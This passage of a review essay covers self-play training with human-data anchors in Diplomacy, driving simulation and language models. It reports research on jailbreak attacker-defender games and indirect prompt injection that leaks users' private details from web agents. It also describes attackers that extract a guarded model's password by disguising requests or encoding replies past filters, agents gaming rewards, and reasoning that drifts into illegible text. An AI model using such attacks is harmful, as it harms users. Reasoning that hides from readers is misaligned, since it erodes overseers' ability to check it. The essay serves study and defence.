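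An earlier agent, FPPI-2, used a modified form of fictitious play to limit its drift from human conventions. It played better than pure imitation, but it scored only 9 per cent in a similar test and was weaker than Diplodocus. This isn't a fair test of fictitious play, because FPPI-2 also had an older network and didn't look ahead.

Three Diplomacy experts also reviewed seven games by each agent without knowing which agent had played them. All three chose a Diplodocus agent as the strongest, the most human-like and the one they would most like to work with, but they disagreed about which was best. One called Diplodocus-Low "very weak", while the other two thought it very strong. The experts said DORA started fights with too many neighbours and predicted people's moves poorly. In one game, it repeatedly played as if Russia would not attack.

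Meta's Cicero, which played the full game with negotiation in 2022, used the same kind of penalty towards human play.

### Driving with half an hour of human data

Traffic has conventions too, and self-play agents have no built-in reason to follow them. Because every other driver is a copy, they may choose either side of the road, or pass closer to each other than a person could safely react to. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, tested whether a KL penalty would help. They used nine-second scenes of real traffic, recorded by self-driving cars, from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. An agent earned 1 point for reaching the recorded vehicle's final position. An agent that collided or left the road was removed from the scene and earned nothing.

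They first trained an imitation policy on 200 scenes, about 30 minutes of driving, and then trained agents by self-play with a penalty of λ · KL(τ‖π). This is piKL's penalty with the two policies swapped, so it becomes infinite if the agent never does something that people sometimes do. Jacob and colleagues had found that the exact form of the penalty mattered little in their games.

Cornelisse and Vinitsky tested how the agents would cope with people by replacing all the other vehicles with recordings of human drivers. In the training scenes, the collision rate rose from 4 to 24 per cent for ordinary self-play agents, but only from 3 to 10 per cent for agents trained with the penalty. The penalty also reduced the agents' average distance from the recorded drivers' positions by about 60 per cent, while the share of agents that reached their goal fell by only about one percentage point.

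They also trained agents directly among recorded vehicles. This lets us compare the effect of the training opponents with that of the human anchor. The table gives results among recorded vehicles in 10,000 new scenes.

| Other vehicles in training | KL penalty | Collisions | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the agent | No | 27.3% | 67.4% |
| Recorded vehicles | No | 19.5% | 71.7% |
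| Copies of the agent | Yes | 14.7% | 76.3% |
| Recorded vehicles | Yes | 11.4% | 72.7% |

Both changes reduced collisions, the penalty more than the change of opponents. Switching from copies to recorded vehicles lowered the collision rate by 8 percentage points without the penalty and 3 with it. Adding the penalty lowered it by 13 points for agents trained with copies and 8 for those trained with recorded vehicles. This is one of the few experiments that vary the opponents and the anchor separately. However, recorded vehicles can't react, so the test only roughly approximates driving among people. The agents were also still improving when training ended.

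### Driving without human recordings

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy at Apple without human recordings. The policy practised for 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in their simulator, Gigaflow. This took under ten days on a single machine with eight GPUs.

One network controls every car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian, with up to 150 of them in each simulated world. Each agent receives a view of its surroundings and its own settings, which specify the vehicle's size and handling and the weight given to each part of the reward. Agents earn reward for reaching their goals, avoiding collisions and keeping to their lanes, and lose it for running red lights, ignoring stop signs or accelerating too sharply.

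The system draws these weights at random for each agent, so some drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. Because an agent can't see the others' settings, it can't assume that an approaching car will behave as it would. This gives the training some of the variety of a population, although all the agents share one network and none are past versions.

Without further training, the policy beat the best specialised programs on three driving benchmarks. On one of them, Waymax, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged only five of these to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. The other vehicles in this test follow the paths of recorded drivers, but a driving model controls how they move along those paths, so this is also not a test with people.

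When the policy controlled every vehicle, with settings that put safety first, it drove more than 3 million kilometres on average between incidents. That figure measures how well it drives with copies of itself. A Waymo benchmark that compares simulated traffic with recordings is a better guide to how human-like its driving is. The policy scored 0.62 for realism on that benchmark, higher than several methods that had learned from human driving.

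### What the rules leave open

Gigaflow used no recordings of human drivers, but its maps and rewards contain human conventions. The maps show each lane's direction and the reward encourages agents to follow it, so they don't have to invent a rule about which side to drive on. This probably helps explain why the policy could drive in both left-hand and right-hand traffic. Training on mirror images of the maps may also have helped.

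In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) note that Gigaflow needed nine separately tuned reward terms, and they try to replace most of these with a small amount of human data. Their agents earned 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 1 for a collision or leaving the road, and a KL penalty kept them close to an imitation policy. The table shows how often the agents caused a collision when driving among recorded vehicles.

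| Human driving data | Collisions caused by the agent |
|---|---|
| None | 2.1% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% |

Thirty minutes of data also raised realism from 0.680 to 0.725, and more data didn't raise it further. These scores may not be comparable with Gigaflow's 0.62, partly because each agent's destination came from the recording.

Even without human data, these agents had a collision of any kind in 2.7 per cent of scenes, about a tenth of the rate in the 2024 study. They also trained for 20 billion steps instead of 140 million, so too little training may explain much of the earlier agents' incompatibility with people, although the two studies used different rewards and tested different vehicles.

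The human data still clearly changed how the agents drove. Without it, they squeezed through narrow gaps and finished in an average of 38 steps, compared with 64 for agents with the penalty. Reinforcement learning usually gives early rewards more weight than later ones, which encourages agents to hurry. Agents without the penalty also caused more severe collisions. The impact changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 miles per hour in 23.3 per cent of the collisions they caused, compared with 2.0 per cent for agents with the penalty.

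SMART, a program that learned to imitate 52 days of human driving, was the most realistic driver, with a realism score of 0.755, but it was not the safest. It caused collisions in 1.6 per cent of scenes. When it controlled every vehicle, 6.1 per cent collided.

Self-play without human data seems to work best when the rules determine most of what each player should do and the rewards penalize breaking them. At a red light, both drivers know who should stop, and drivers who ignore each other risk a crash that harms them both. Training against varied opponents then teaches an agent not to rely on everyone following the rules. In no-press Diplomacy, by contrast, the rules don't specify whose attack to support. Training with more varied partners, as in fictitious co-play, might prepare an agent for more conventions, but Bakhtin and colleagues noted in 2022 that nobody had shown such methods to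 be competitive with people in a large game like Diplomacy.

Good rewards and varied opponents can also be hard to design for driving. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to build on Gigaflow's ideas for the streets of Tartu, Estonia. The agents used the correct lanes for turning and crossed junctions without collisions in constructed tests, but they did worse than Gigaflow on two of its benchmarks. They ignored stop signs, found ways to game the reward at traffic lights, and relied too much on other vehicles to cooperate. *SHRED* (2026) argues that Gigaflow's variety comes mainly from the settings given to one shared network, since all its road users have the same basic model of movement. Its alternative gives cars, cyclists and pedestrians their own rewards, goals and ways of moving.

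Researchers also disagree about how far human data should shape self-play. *SPACeR* (2025) uses a large model of human driving as the anchor, because agents that only maximise reward may behave unpredictably around people. *TerraZero* (2026) objects that an imitation penalty ties agents to the recorded behaviour and keeps them from exploring beyond it. How serious this is depends on the size of the penalty. In the 2024 driving study, replaying the human actions took vehicles off the road in more than 12 per cent of cases because the data contained errors, but agents trained with the penalty left the road in only 2 to 4 per cent. In Diplomacy, one expert found Diplodocus-Low very human-like even though some of its moves were stronger than a person would make.

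## Language models trained against each other

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. Developers usually then train it by reinforcement learning, for example by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. If the reward instead depends on a contest with another model, developers must choose the opponent, as they do when training AI to play Go or StarCraft.

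Like AlphaStar and unlike AlphaGo Zero, a language model trained this way starts from human data. Before its first game, it writes much as people do, and its training text describes many games and how people play them. Researchers often add a KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its starting version. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) uses this penalty while training one model to both set tasks and answer them. The penalty only indirectly keeps the model human-like, because the starting version may have moved away from human writing in earlier training.

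Researchers use the term "self-play" loosely for language models. *SPADE* (2026) includes under this name a method in which a model learns to tell its own answers from human ones. Another, R-Zero, trains one copy of a model to set problems and another to solve them, and stops improving after a few rounds. Zero-sum contests between language models are closer to the self-play of game-playing agents.

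### One model playing both sides

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained a single model to play both sides of three text games: noughts and crosses, a tiny version of poker, and a simple negotiation. The model writes out its reasoning before each move. Its only reward comes at the end of the game and is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

Some games favour one side, so a win from the other side can be more impressive. The system therefore keeps a running average of the reward for each side of each game and subtracts that average from the result. If the model averages 0.4 when it moves first and −0.4 when it moves second, a win worth 1 counts as about 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second.

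Self-play on the three games raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning from 34.0 to 44.5 per cent. A copy trained to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model scored 39.7 per cent. A Llama model already trained to follow instructions gained much less, rising from 23.9 to 25.9 per cent with self-play and to 25.0 per cent with imitation.

Liu, Yu and colleagues also trained models against fixed opponents. Training against a player that moved at random collapsed. Against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, the model's win rate rose from zero to 62.5 per cent, but it improved less on the reasoning tests than the self-play model. The researchers conclude that it had learned to exploit a fixed opponent. They contrast this with the self-play model, which won between 50.9 and 52.3 per cent of games against a copy of itself from 16 steps earlier. Those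 win rates are weak evidence of continued learning, and the reasoning scores are more convincing, because a model that had stopped improving would also win about half its games against a recent copy.

The self-play model won 59.5 per cent of matches against the stronger Gemini 2.0 Flash, averaged over six games, three of which it had never trained on. The base model won 18.7 per cent. But a standard instruction-tuned model won 57.6 per cent without self-play, so ordinary further training may provide much of the same improvement.

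### Attackers and defenders

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and people look for wordings that get around the refusal. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a game in which one model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites requests, half of them harmful and half harmless. It tries to make the harmful ones look innocent and the harmless ones look suspicious. The defender replies without seeing the attacker's reasoning, and a separate model judges the result. The defender loses points for harmful answers and for refusing harmless requests, so it can't win by refusing everything. A KL penalty keeps the shared model close to its starting point.

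Liu, Jiang and colleagues prove that if a simplified version of this game reaches a Nash equilibrium, the defender gives a safe reply to every possible prompt. The proof assumes that a refusal always scores zero, so the defender can guarantee itself at least zero by refusing everything. If some prompt led it to give an answer that scored below zero, the attacker would do better by always sending that prompt, and the game would not be at equilibrium. The guarantee depends on the judge recognising harmful answers, and the researchers acknowledge that an exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice.

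The experiments compared self-play with training on a fixed collection of attacks. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network). The first three columns of figures give the percentage of attacks that succeeded on different tests. The last gives the percentage of ordinary answers that an automatic judge preferred to those of GPT-4o.

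| Training | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak | DAN | Preferred to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9 | 74.2 | 21.7 | 36.9 |
| Fixed attacks | 9.4 | 51.4 | 12.2 | 22.5 |
| Self-play | 5.4 | 27.2 | 4.0 | 21.0 |
| Fixed attacks, with ordinary conversation | 12.2 | 50.5 | 10.4 | 35.5 |
| Self-play, with ordinary conversation | 8.0 | 37.2 | 10.6 | 38.1 |

Self-play made the model safer on most tests than training on fixed attacks did. Both methods made its normal answers much worse unless the training included examples of ordinary conversation. These examples used the original model's replies, so they also helped keep the trained model close to the original.

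The changing opponent also made the attacks more varied and harder to predict. When the researchers trained an attacker against a defender that never changed, 86.3 per cent of its attacks relied on the same tactic. No tactic accounted for more than 30 per cent of the self-play attacker's attempts. The original model's perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for it to predict, was 8.62 for the first attacker's attacks and 24.74 for the self-play attacks. That is roughly the difference between choosing each token from 9 equally likely options and choosing it from 25. Both attackers were trained by reinforcement learning, so that alone can't explain the difference. Apart from the changing defender, the main difference is that the self-play attacker shared its network with the defender.

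### The latest attacker or all the past ones

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison of opponents in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety*. They trained agents that carry out tasks on web pages, such as booking a flight, while holding a user's private details. A second model, the attacker, inserts text into the page to trick the agent into revealing those details, which is called an indirect prompt injection. The attacker wins if any of the details leak, and the agent wins if it finishes the task before that happens.

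Both models first imitated successful episodes from larger models, then trained by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. In each round, the agent faced attackers drawn with equal probability from all versions so far, which is fictitious self-play. The attacker trained only against the latest agent, much like a main exploiter in AlphaStar's league, except that it was never reset to its starting point.

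The table shows how often agents based on Google's Gemma 3 12B leaked information. In the second row, the attacker's network stayed fixed, but a search program kept revising the attacks. AgentDojo is a separate test with unfamiliar tasks and attacks.

| Attackers in training | Leaks against the attacker from latest-only training | Leaks against the attacker from pool training | Average over four attackers | AgentDojo |
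|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 11% | 55% | 19% | 6.3% |
| Fixed network, revised attacks | 9% | 39% | 15% | 6.5% |
| Latest version only | 10% | 41% | 15% | 6.6% |
| All past versions | 6% | 34% | 12% | 5.4% |

The pool-trained agent had an advantage in the third column because it had practised against earlier versions of that attacker. The second column is better evidence for the pool, because there the agent trained only against the latest version had the advantage of having trained against that attacker, yet it still leaked more often.

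The AgentDojo results are less clear. SPAG, an older method that Wang, Li and colleagues adapted to this setting, also paired the agent with the latest attacker, and its agent had the same leak rate of 5.4 per cent. The benefits also depended on the model. When they repeated the training with Qwen3 14B, the finished agent leaked in 17 per cent of cases against the final attacker, compared with 12 per cent for the original model.

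### Programs that language models write

Other researchers leave the language model unchanged and use it to write game-playing programs. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) does this for Core War, a 1984 game in which programs called warriors share a computer's memory and try to make each other crash. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini rewrites existing warriors, and a quality-diversity algorithm keeps the best one of each type.

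The first experiments used fixed opponents, with a separate search for each of 294 human-written warriors to find a program that could beat it. Of these warriors, 283 lost to or drew with at least one of the resulting programs. But the average program beat or drew with only 27.9 per cent of the human-written warriors, because it had adapted to the one it trained against.

In the main experiment, each round produced a new warrior to fight the winners of earlier rounds, all in the same battle. When ten past winners took part, the warriors formed 77 per cent fewer rock-paper-scissors cycles than when only the latest did. This agrees with the forgetting seen in AlphaStar under pure self-play. But warriors did better against unfamiliar human-written programs as the rounds went on, regardless of how many past winners took part, so they didn't need a long history to become less specialised.

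Kumar and colleagues ran the process from 96 different starting warriors. Over time, the warriors from separate runs became more alike in which human programs they beat, but their code stayed just as varied. This convergence was weak and showed up only across many runs. The researchers didn't measure whether the warriors' tactics resembled those of human-written ones. But one example warrior copies itself through memory and scatters instructions that crash opponents, and people had used both tactics before.

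*Foundation Model Self-Play* (Dharna, Lu and Clune, 2025) compares plain self-play with methods that also look for variety. In plain self-play, the language model keeps one program for each side and tries to improve it against the other. The method that combines improvement with variety keeps many programs. It adds any program unlike those it already has, and replaces a similar one only if the new program plays better.

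In a chasing game, the combined method produced strategies from several fields of computer science, including tree search and Kalman filters, which estimate where a moving object will go. These would be unusual for an agent that learned from random play, but they are textbook methods that appeared in the language model's training text. The best programs matched or beat several human-designed ones, but those from the combined method were not significantly better than those from plain self-play.

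The methods' results differed more in Gandalf, a game in which a program has to get a secret password out of a guarded language model. These attacking programs faced seven fixed defences. The sixth uses another model to screen incoming requests, and the combined method's attackers beat it 90 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for plain self-play. When the language model wrote new attackers without learning how earlier ones had done, they never got past the fifth or sixth defence.

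No attacker beat the seventh, which combines the filters of the third to sixth. Some had learned to disguise the request, and others to get the password out in a code that the filter on replies missed, but none could do everything at once. A collection of specialists can therefore cover most of the known weaknesses without producing one strong player.

Dharna and colleagues then had the language model write new defences. Within ten rounds, these stopped all 18 of the strong attackers chosen for the test, but the attackers didn't get a chance to adapt.

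### When models stop using ordinary language

Players who share a reward can benefit from any code they both understand, even if no one else does. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) describes a 2018 experiment in which simple agents invented a language-like code from scratch. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) reports that agents that already communicated in human language also drifted far from ordinary usage when Lee, Cho and Kiela rewarded them only for succeeding at a task. In 2020, Lazaridou and colleagues saw words change meaning in games where agents had to tell each other which object they meant.

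This drift resembles the private hints of self-play agents in Hanabi, but it can also happen when a model trains alone. Sullivan and Koller studied models that write out their reasoning and earn a reward only if the final answer is correct. They define language drift as the KL divergence of the model from human writing, averaged over prompts:

drift = average of KL(*P*‖π)

where *P* gives the probabilities of what people would write and π those of the model. They prove that this kind of reinforcement learning sets no upper limit on drift, because the reward ignores the reasoning. Training a model to imitate a fixed set of examples does set a limit, since the examples themselves are a fixed distance from human writing.

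Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on drift limits the reward a model can earn. This result is less alarming than it sounds, because their definition of drift covers answers as well as reasoning. Suppose people answer a question correctly 90 per cent of the time. Counting only whether the answer is right, a model that is correct 99.9 per cent of the time has a divergence of 0.37. At 99.9999 per cent the divergence is 1.06, and it grows without limit as the model approaches perfect accuracy, even if the model explains its answers in clear English. They reply that on problems people usually get wrong, better answers require reasoning that differs from what people would write. That is true, but a correct proof can differ from most people's attempts and still be readable.

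Their experiments are better evidence that reasoning can become harder to follow. The researchers trained three small models on school mathematics problems, by imitation or by reinforcement learning, with five runs of each. Other language models then tried to guess each trained model's answer from part of its reasoning. For Llama and Gemma, the reasoning was harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after imitation, but for Qwen there was almost no difference. Qwen could already solve many of the problems, and about two thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop after giving an answer. They conclude that drift comes mainly from learning something new.

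The Llama and Gemma runs also drifted in different directions. Models from separate reinforcement learning runs were worse at following each other's reasoning than models from separate imitation runs. Hanabi agents from separate runs had the same trouble, but these language models had trained without a partner. Models can therefore develop private habits of expression without self-play, at least when they have 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and are trained on a single set of problems.

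### Whether the reasoning stays readable

Developers and safety researchers read a model's reasoning partly to learn what it is trying to do, so unreadable reasoning is a bigger problem than an odd chess opening. Sullivan and Koller quote a passage of internal reasoning from OpenAI's GPT-5 that includes the lines "But forging above" and "Ear illusions". They also describe DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason by reinforcement learning and often switched between English and Chinese. A penalty for mixing languages made its reasoning more readable but lowered its performance.

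Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, tested 14 models and found that three of them, R1, R1-Zero and QwQ, often mixed nonsensical phrases and random words into their reasoning before giving a coherent answer. The reasoning of Anthropic's Claude models was more readable. Some of the effect may have come from how hosting companies ran the models. When *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* repeated the R1 experiment with a different hosting company, the average illegibility score fell from 4.30 to 2.30. No example scored above 5, whereas 29.4 per cent had originally scored above 7.

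Self-play can also make a model stop writing out its reasoning. When Liu, Yu and colleagues removed the separate averages for each side of each game, their model went from writing about 2,000 characters of reasoning to almost none, and its score on the reasoning tests fell from 44 to 40 per cent. With the averages, it kept writing 1,300 to 1,500 characters and its score rose from 40 to 47 per cent. The model played against its latest copy in both cases, so self-play does not inevitably cause this collapse. The model stopped explaining its moves, rather than explaining them in a private code, because nothing in the reward required an explanation.

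None of these experiments compares how readable a model's reasoning is after self-play with how readable it is when the same model is trained alone. Odd reasoning in a leading model is therefore poor evidence that its developer trained it against other models. Wang, Li and colleagues include researchers from Google and Google DeepMind, but they trained Gemma and Qwen, which anyone can download, so their results don't show how Google trains Gemini.

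### What a league could and couldn't fix

The best argument for a league is that a single attacker misses too many kinds of attack. In the attack-and-defence game of Liu, Jiang and colleagues, every attack was a single message. When they later tested the trained defenders with X-Teaming, a method that plans an attack over several messages, its success rate fell only from 76 to 66 per cent against the 14-billion-parameter model and from 88 to 80 per cent against a smaller one. A league could include exploiters that specialise in multi-message attacks, false information or misleading tool descriptions. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026) moves in this direction by training an attacker to create six kinds of attack on agents that use tools, though it has one attacker model rather than a league.

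*MAGIC* (2026) freezes the attacker while the defender learns, then trains the attacker. A league would also keep past attackers in training. The results from Gemma and Core War suggest that this would make the defender less likely to forget how to handle old attacks.

It is less clear that a league would find the weaknesses that matter. Wang, Li and colleagues compared agents and attackers at the same stage of training. The attackers succeeded 22 per cent of the time after imitation, 24 per cent after five rounds of reinforcement learning, 31 per cent after ten and 37 per cent after fifteen. Although the agents trained against every past attacker and got better at resisting any given one, new attackers improved faster. Fifteen rounds may be too few to show the long-term trend. In Go, nine rounds of attack and defence also left the defender open to new attacks.

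A defender's record against its training partners can make it look safer than it is. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) reports that its defender was, as expected, relatively robust against the attacker it trained with. In a hiding game in *Beyond Successful Play* (2026), a language model trained against a frozen copy of itself earned about 27 points per match against a simple opponent but lost to GPT-5.4 by 10 to 12 points.

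Two recent studies of card-playing agents, which weren't language models, show that the mixture of opponents matters as well as their number. In *Alpha-Kitten* (2026), the agents that played at least half their training games against fixed outside opponents did best against outsiders, including language models. But those same agents ranked 17.7th on average when all 20 trained agents played each other. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026), agents trained against their latest version did slightly better than agents trained against a pool of past versions, though the researchers suggest that the pool might help with longer training. A league of language models would face the same trade-off, and each game would take far more computing power.

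Whether a league would encourage private language depends on the rewards. An attacker gains nothing by helping the defender understand it, so contests give the two sides little reason to develop a shared code. Models that work as a team have a reason to, especially if their partners are always copies of themselves. Changing the partners often would make a private code less useful, as it did in Hanabi and Overcooked, but partners that are all language models might still settle on messages that people can't read. Changing partners also would not address the drift that Sullivan and Koller found in models that trained alone, because that drift arises when the reward doesn't depend on how the model reasons.
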